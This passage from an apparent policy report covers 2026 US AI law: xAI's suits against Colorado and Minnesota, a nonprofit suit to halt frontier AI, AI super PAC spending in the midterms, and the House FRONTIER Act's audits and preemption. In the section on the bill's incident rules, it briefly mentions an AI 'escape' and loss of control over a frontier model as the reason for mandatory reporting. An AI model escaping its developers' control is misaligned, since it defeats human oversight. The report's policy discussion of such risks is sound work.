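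The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes draft rules dated August 11 and a comment period scheduled to run until at least October 26. The office must finish the rules before the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If it adopted them on December 20, for example, xAI could wait until mid-January to file, and for at least the first weeks of 2027 Colorado companies would have duties that the state had promised not to enforce. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that enforcement was still suspended.

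xAI will probably have to amend its complaint. The equal protection claim has lost its main target, because developers no longer have a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The claim about compelled speech has lost much less, since the new law consists largely of notices and documentation. If the case continues, it may therefore become mostly a dispute about disclosure, which would make it more relevant to the frontier laws than it was in April.

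Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the federal intervention could encourage private challenges to other states' AI laws. In July, xAI sued over another state's AI law.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" images with AI, which means adding realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) calls it the country's first such law. A violation can cost up to $500,000. xAI said that if a user managed to produce a covered image, the platform could be liable even if it had forbidden the conduct and did not know about it.

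xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. Its own policies already prohibit sexualized images of real people without their consent, so it presented the case as a dispute about liability and overbreadth.

On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief in which the government gives a court its views without becoming a party. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. This was a much weaker step than joining the Colorado case. The restraint may reflect the White House's promise not to target state laws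 that protect children and consumers, since a ban on fake nude images is an especially sympathetic example of such a law.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. On July 31 he denied an emergency order, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and asked for help only three days before it took effect. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay. He also found no irreparable harm to xAI, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

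xAI appealed the same day. Frank did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment, so the decision is a practical victory for Minnesota but says nothing about how far a state may regulate what AI tools produce.

### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, something no legislature had done. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

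The plaintiffs accuse the AI developers of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These public warnings help the plaintiffs because they make it hard for the companies to deny the danger.

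The nonprofits could not have sued under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair-competition law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. They cannot get damages under it, but a judge who finds a violation can order the company to stop, which is mainly what the nonprofits want.

In September, two months before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to stop AI before a disaster happened. California law gives them good reasons:

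- Since 2004 a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending its own resources to respond to the practice, but it must have done so as part of an existing mission and not just to prepare a lawsuit.
- A federal court would also require an injury that has happened or is imminent. A risk that everyone might die in some future year threatens the plaintiffs no more than anybody else.
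- California judges can decline to act under this law if they would have to settle complex policy questions that belong to a legislature or an agency. Whether the country should stop developing frontier AI is plainly such a question.
- The legislature has already dealt with the subject, by choosing disclosure in SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047.

The last obstacle is weaker than it looks. Courts have held that the unfair-competition law cannot prohibit what the legislature has expressly permitted, but SB 53 does not expressly permit a company to build whatever it wants once it has published a safety framework.

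The most serious problem with a court-ordered halt is one of policy. A judge would have to decide which training runs count as frontier development and supervise five large companies indefinitely, while their competitors in China and elsewhere carried on. A narrower order, such as one requiring a company to keep a safeguard it has advertised, would be much easier to justify. The plaintiffs might also gain access to internal documents if the case survives the first motions to dismiss.

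State officials have used similar laws more cautiously. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on October 14, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four days after the nonprofits sued, relying partly on the same unfair-competition law. These officials can sue without having lost money, and they complain about specific conduct that has already happened. That makes their cases much more likely to succeed, though none of them would stop frontier development.

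The nonprofits' case was about three weeks old in early December. Defendants usually have several weeks just to respond, so a decision on whether frontier development is an unfair business practice was still a long way off.

### Free speech and the frontier laws

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's law by early December 2026. Addicting Info's late October survey of the legal fight described the frontier laws but named Colorado as the test case. The lack of lawsuits may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most at stake, supported the Illinois law. The Justice Department would also need a new argument, because the frontier laws have nothing to do with race or sex.

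Companies may already have waited too long to get an emergency order against SB 53, because one that has complied with the law for almost a year will struggle to convince a judge that it needs such an order. Suing over the RAISE Act in late December, just before it takes effect, would repeat xAI's mistake in Minnesota. A company that delays could still win in the end, but it would have to obey the law in the meantime.

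The First Amendment argument is that a law requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak. Whether such a law survives depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

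In the Colorado case, xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertisements. But xAI's own examples of purely factual disclosures include calorie counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat. Federal appeals courts upheld both requirements under *Zauderer*, though neither was mainly about misleading advertising. The calorie ruling came from the appeals court that covers New York, so it would help the state defend its RAISE Act.

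California is in a weaker legal position because of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the appeals court that covers the state blocked part of a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A safety framework is also a company's account of its own policies, so a developer that considers AI catastrophes far-fetched could argue that the state is forcing it to take a side. But SB 53 covers weapons, theft and loss of control, which are less a matter of opinion than hate speech is. The requirement to report incidents is even easier to defend, because those reports describe events.

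The closest test so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sought to block the law, arguing that it violated free speech, took trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused because xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company with more specific evidence might have a stronger case.

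xAI appealed to the same court that decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief supporting California, argues that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed test. If the court agrees, SB 53 will be fairly secure. If it applies strict scrutiny even to a summary of training data, all three frontier laws will be in trouble, although its rulings do not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

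Even under a strict test, the frontier laws are easier to defend than Colorado's in one respect. xAI argued that Colorado could test AI systems for bias itself and publish the results. A state cannot do that with a model that a company uses only internally, and it has no reliable way to learn that someone has stolen a model's weights unless the company reports it. But xAI also argued that a state has little need to compel developers to disclose what they already publish, and the largest developers already publish safety frameworks.

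The claim about trade secrets is weaker here because SB 53 lets companies redact them. NetChoice, a technology trade group, makes a broader argument against Colorado's law, that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments. That argument is also weaker here because none of the frontier laws specifies what a developer's model should say.

### Interstate commerce after the pork decision

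*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa housed their pigs. The Supreme Court let the ban stand, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere.

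xAI relies on a footnote in that decision. It distinguishes the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions in other states by people with no connection to the regulating state. Colorado's 2024 law protected any Colorado resident, wherever that person was. In xAI's example, a Colorado resident visits a clinic in another state, the clinic uses Grok to make a medical decision, and xAI becomes liable in Colorado. That is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted definition, and a court could deal with it by limiting the law to decisions made in Colorado.

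This argument hardly works against SB 53. xAI itself points out that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state is regulating in-state companies. The argument is somewhat stronger against New York and Illinois, whose laws affect how companies in California manage their models. But those companies sell to New Yorkers and Illinoisans, just as the Iowa farmers sold to Californians, so they have a connection to those states.

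Opponents could still use the *Pike* test, under which a law is invalid if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about the test in the pork case. Some thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, and others thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden. But four justices would have let the farmers' claim proceed.

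xAI could argue against Colorado that the burden was high, because it might have to retrain Grok, and the benefit low, because other laws already prohibited discrimination. Both arguments are weaker against the frontier laws, because those laws require no retraining and no federal statute makes developers manage catastrophic risk.

Of the duties on frontier developers, Illinois's audit requirement is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A developer cannot limit an audit of its safety practices to the copies of a model it sells in Illinois, whereas a farmer can in principle raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. A challenger could argue that the audit lets one state supervise an entire national company. Illinois would probably reply that an annual audit costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

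## Campaign spending in the 2026 elections

Elections affect state AI laws indirectly, by determining who controls the institutions that decide whether those laws stand. In November 2026 Americans elected the whole House, about a third of the Senate, and most governors and state legislatures. A group that wants Congress to override state AI laws can try to elect members who will vote to do so. It can also spend heavily against a legislator who wrote one of those laws, hoping to deter others from writing similar ones.

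Both rely mainly on super PACs. A super PAC can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it buys its own ads, which the candidates don't control. Each of the two main AI networks runs one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### What the committees wanted

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, with more than $100 million. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, the Senate had removed the moratorium on July 1, and California's SB 53 was less than three weeks from final passage. The group's first four states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, which included all three states that later enacted frontier laws. In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*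 (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them. It mentioned a federal and state agenda but not preemption.

The demand for preemption became explicit within three months. In October the group created a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run policy ads without naming its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as seeking federal, not state, regulation and seemingly ready to target politicians who wanted state rules. On November 24 the group began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). At the time, House leaders were still trying to add preemption to the defense bill.

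It is unclear how much the Senate vote contributed to the founding of Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) presents the industry's election spending as following from that vote. But Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The founders also had a successful model in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had funded. The timing fits a reaction to the vote but does not show that there was one, because anyone who wanted to influence the 2026 midterms would have started raising money in 2025 anyway.

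In September 2025, Meta, which had lobbied for the moratorium, launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state candidates across the country. CIO Dive reported that Meta was worried about restrictive state AI laws and pointed to more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced that year. Meta also started a committee for California alone, warning that "Sacramento’s regulatory environment" could block progress in AI, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

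If Meta could elect enough friendly state legislators, it would have less need for Congress to override state laws. There are fifty legislatures to influence, but state races usually cost much less than federal ones. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas.

Public First, the main network on the other side, launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). It wants stronger safeguards than Leading the Future does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go to elections.

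Rogelberg suggests that a slow Congress suits Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state rules suits Public First. The first claim is doubtful because when Congress does nothing, developers avoid federal rules, but the state laws that Leading the Future wants to override stay in force.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its top target. It began running ads in December 2025, while Governor Hochul was rewriting the act, and eventually spent about $8 million against him. Stan reported that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg put the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million.

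Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on June 23, 2026, with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. The result did little to help opponents of the RAISE Act, because Lasher had cosponsored it and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Voters heard less about AI than the spending might suggest. Leading the Future's "chaotic patchwork" ad was about the RAISE Act, but *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two networks' ads in nearly 50 races largely avoided the subject. Leading the Future had good reason to avoid it, because 57% of voters in a March NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and an industry group gains little by reminding people that the candidate it opposes wants to regulate AI. Public First had a different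 reason, since few voters choose a candidate on this issue. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

The ads may have been aimed partly at other politicians. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted to show them that it would support them. Legislators in other states could get both messages by following the race, even if they never saw an ad.

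Bores's defeat is weak evidence that such a threat works. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Leading the Future did not claim credit. Asked about the result for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

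Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, argued that the attack on Bores had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. His account leaves out the $19 million that pro-safety groups spent on Bores's side, which could easily explain much of the rise. But those groups might not have spent most of that money if Leading the Future had not attacked him.

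The day before the primary, Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, gave a more general reason to expect the threat to fail. She argued that Fairshake could punish critics of cryptocurrency because most voters weren't paying attention to the issue, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. The Blue Rose ranking suggests that she overstates how much they care. She may still be right that the threat will fail, because a candidate can use an attack funded by an unpopular industry to their advantage even if voters have other priorities.

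What other legislators did is better evidence than the Manhattan result:

- AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March 2026 and mostly lost, as Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported. Two months later, with the ads against Bores already months old, the Illinois House passed its frontier law without a single vote against.
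- Doug Fiefia, whose transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the Utah Senate on the same day that Bores lost. He had campaigned against AI super PAC money, and promised to keep working on AI policy.
- Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law, both ran for Congress in 2026. Neither evidently thought that having regulated AI would ruin his chances.

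All of these people had already committed themselves in public, and the threat would work best on those who hadn't. Legislators seldom announce that they've decided not to introduce a bill, so successful deterrence would leave almost no public evidence. Deterrence is also more plausible in places that get less attention than Manhattan. In many states a legislative campaign costs far less than a congressional one, and a small fraction of $8 million could overwhelm it, perhaps before any friendly super PAC noticed. The evidence counts against the idea that Leading the Future frightened state legislators in general, but it can't rule out that it deterred some of them from introducing bills.

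### The November results

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories. The most detailed breakdown is in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* by Molly White (2026), a writer who tracks election spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. She counted a general-election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if the polls were close. Safe bets made up 61% of the contests in which the two industries spent money but received only 18% of the roughly $250 million spent, while competitive contests received 72%.

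By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive general-election races, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. These results are a poor measure of how opponents of state AI laws did, because about two thirds of the money came from cryptocurrency groups and the AI money came from both sides of the argument over regulation. Three of the nine losses, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, involved no reported AI money. Leading the Future lost only one of the nine races, in South Carolina.

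| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed Republican Darline Graham | Democrat Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future backed Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, opposed her in the general election | Democrat Don Davis |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First opposed Republican Gabe Evans | Democrat Manny Rutinel |
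| Alabama 2nd district | Public First backed Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Democrat Shomari Figures |
| Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed the Republicans | Democrats |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First backed Republican Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts, over an independent |

Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. Which AI camp had helped the Republican made no visible difference. This pattern looks much more like a party wave than a verdict on AI. Pannell notes in *US Midterms* (2026) that Texas went Democratic for the first time since 1988 and Kansas for the first time since 1932. In a Gallup poll before the election, Americans ranked the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top priorities.

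The AI networks also stayed out of most of the races that decided control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. This spending therefore can't have had much to do with the Democratic majority.

The committees described the results more favorably. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although Marques, whom it had backed in Alabama, lost in the same wave. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future could get a similar win rate from its safe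 seats, and it would mean equally little. Sam Altman, whose company's president is among Leading the Future's biggest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Neither a high win rate in safe seats nor losses in competitive ones can show whether campaign spending works. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, and she lost. She might have lost by more without the money, but she might also have done better, since Andrews attacked her as "Data Center Darline" and support from AI investors can't have helped her counter that attack. Testing these possibilities would require comparing her with similar candidates in similar states who did not get the money, and there are few of these in a single election with a strong national swing.

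The best evidence that AI itself influenced votes comes from ballot measures, where people answer one question and party matters less. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures, Stan reports. But someone can vote against a data center because of its water use or effect on electricity bills without having an opinion on safety frameworks or on whether California or Congress should require them.

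The safe seats may matter more for preemption than the defeats do. White thinks the super PACs spend on safe seats to buy or reward loyalty, as well as to improve their win rates. Members in these seats will usually be in Congress whichever party wins nationally, and many will vote on any bill to override state laws. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' spending in both parties would "certainly" affect how members vote. His claim is too confident, but he is right to look for the spending's effect in members' votes, and the first real test will be a vote on preemption in the new Congress.

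The election also changed who can put such a bill on the agenda. The Republican chairs of the Senate and House commerce committees proposed the 2025 moratorium, but Democrats will chair both committees from January 2027. In Colorado, Rutinel replaces Evans, who had urged the Commerce Department to put specific state laws on its list. Within weeks of the election, sponsors of the leading House bill were changing its text to protect stronger state rules.

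Not every Democratic gain replaced a supporter of the moratorium. Susan Collins of Maine, who lost to a Democrat, was one of the few Republican senators to oppose it before the 99–1 vote. President Trump, who wants state laws overridden, keeps his veto until January 2029, so the new majority can block preemption much more easily than it can enact a federal safety law.

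## Federal AI bills in Congress in 2026

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, which was one of the main complaints about it. In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange. The leading House proposal would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors, and its critics mostly objected to how much state law it would override.

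### The White House recommendation and the Senate bills

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendation that Trump's December order had requested. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists its seven priorities. Six concern children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation and the workforce, and the seventh is a federal framework that preempts "cumbersome" state AI laws. None of the seven headings mentions catastrophic risk. The administration apparently included children and intellectual property to gain votes that the moratorium had lacked, since child-safety groups and artists had been among the moratorium's most effective opponents.

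By mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported. Several prominent Senate proposals treat state law very differently:

- Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act (September 2025) would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. It leaves state laws alone.
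- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing program before release. It has no general preemption clause.
- Dick Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act (September 2025) would let people sue over harm from defective AI products. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states give people stronger protection.
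- Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft (March 2026) would place a duty of care on AI developers and override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, came closest to trading state rules for federal ones. The most detailed bargaining was in the House.

### The June draft

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The Institute for Law & AI called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in committee, had accepted substantial federal duties for developers, and Trahan had accepted preemption, for which she was already facing criticism.

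Many of the federal duties came from the state frontier laws. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. It also included incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

The draft's audit requirements went further than any state's. Every large developer would have had to hire an organization licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to check twice a year whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires only the first check. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, which currently gets $15 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

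In return, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still apply their general laws, hear common-law claims such as product liability, and regulate what happens after deployment.

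The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. The audit requirement would have expired the same day, though the office's summary did not mention this. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers just as the federal audits stopped. But companies could have lobbied Congress to renew the preemption and let the audits lapse.

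The draft's effect on the existing frontier laws was unclear. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) described SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that Congress would "federalize", and put California's training-data law, AB 2013, in a separate group that Congress would preempt. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no such distinction. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws.

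As worded, the draft would have blocked a state rule on testing a model before release, because such a rule regulates development. It probably would not have blocked a duty to report an incident after release. Judges might have had to go through SB 53 duty by duty, striking some provisions and leaving others in force.

### Objections to the draft

Safety groups had begun campaigning before the text came out. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

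Carson was right about the ceiling, because if a disaster in 2027 had shown that developers needed a further safeguard during training, no state could have required it until the preemption expired. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made a weaker version of this argument, telling the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". But most such laws govern products already in use, which the draft let states keep regulating, and it did offer twice-yearly audits in return. Her complaint applies better to future laws, such as a requirement to test models for risks to children before release.

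House Democrats joined the unions and consumer advocates in opposing the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. But three of the six members behind the draft were Democrats. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, one of them, Scott Peters of California, called it "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

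The Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

The industry had less reason to complain, since it had asked for a national standard for years. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that also included outside audits and evaluations for severe risks. The industry was most likely to object to the audits, because the trade group TechNet had just objected to weaker ones in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depended on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The House draft has the same problem, because an auditor would have to judge whether a framework was adequate without an agreed way to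 measure that.

The sponsors replied that states would keep an important role, because their attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and sue over violations. Trahan's office compared this to the Clean Air Act, but that law generally lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power plants, while the draft let them enforce only the federal rules on development. The office also argued that focusing disclosure on the largest developers would spare startups and open-source developers, which addressed Andreessen Horowitz's main complaint about state laws.

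Five days after releasing the text, Trahan told reporters that "something needs to happen this year" and signaled that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bill about catastrophic risk. They dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and its sections on workers, education and research.

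The new preemption clause covered much less of state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophes. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too.

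This won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the bill, the Office of Lori Trahan announced. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still not satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

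In the July clause, the sponsors gave up preempting most other AI laws but were harsher on the frontier laws. The clause preempted those laws' main duties, whether they applied before or after deployment, and its preemption was permanent instead of limited to three years. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

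The word "new" in the clause could cause a dispute that deleting it would have avoided. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they date from 2025, so the state may keep enforcing them. A developer would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements, and would cite the sponsors' summary as proof of their intent. The developer's reading makes more sense of the bill as a whole, but courts give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary from one member's office.

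The bill would also end the states' powers as soon as the president signed it, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. There might be some months when neither California nor the federal government could make a company follow its framework. The sponsors could easily fix this by starting the preemption when the federal duties begin.

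### What the federal duties would add

The bill divides developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A startup that has raised and spent $2 billion but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, but it would be exempt from the main duties in the three state laws. New York's legislators had tried to cover such companies in the first version of the RAISE Act.

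A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds, and the 10^26 threshold for computing power, but not lower them. This restriction is strange because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework, on terms very close to Illinois's law. A very large developer would also need a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and none of the state laws has such a test.

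The assessor could recommend changes, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although it lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until such rules exist, the main pressure on the company would be the requirement to publish a redacted copy of the report.

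If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a formal finding. No state law gives officials this power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration had already been delaying releases without a statute governing when it could, so developers might value this limit more than relief from state laws. The administration could try to get around the limit by giving another reason for a delay.

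The federal incident rules are clearly better than the state rules they would displace, because they would close the gap in SB 53 that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Lori Trahan cited the escape when she introduced the bill that same week, arguing in a statement from her office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

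Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million. It would owe far less under any of the state laws if state courts treated the missing audit as one violation. State attorneys general could sue, but their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for a small sum.

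### The November revisions

On November 19, just over two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan revised the bill to preserve stricter state laws. The federal standard would now be a minimum rather than a maximum, as safety groups had wanted since June.

The revision was a large change for Obernolte to accept. In July his office had presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A floor gives developers much less uniformity, because states can add stricter rules. The election probably made the revision easier to propose, since Trahan would soon be in the majority and Republicans would have less bargaining power.

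Reports of the November revisions concern state law, so the table has dashes for the other terms.

| | June 4 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Revisions, November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | — |
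| Audits | Compliance and adequacy, twice a year | Large: compliance, every year. Very large: also adequacy, at least every six months | — |
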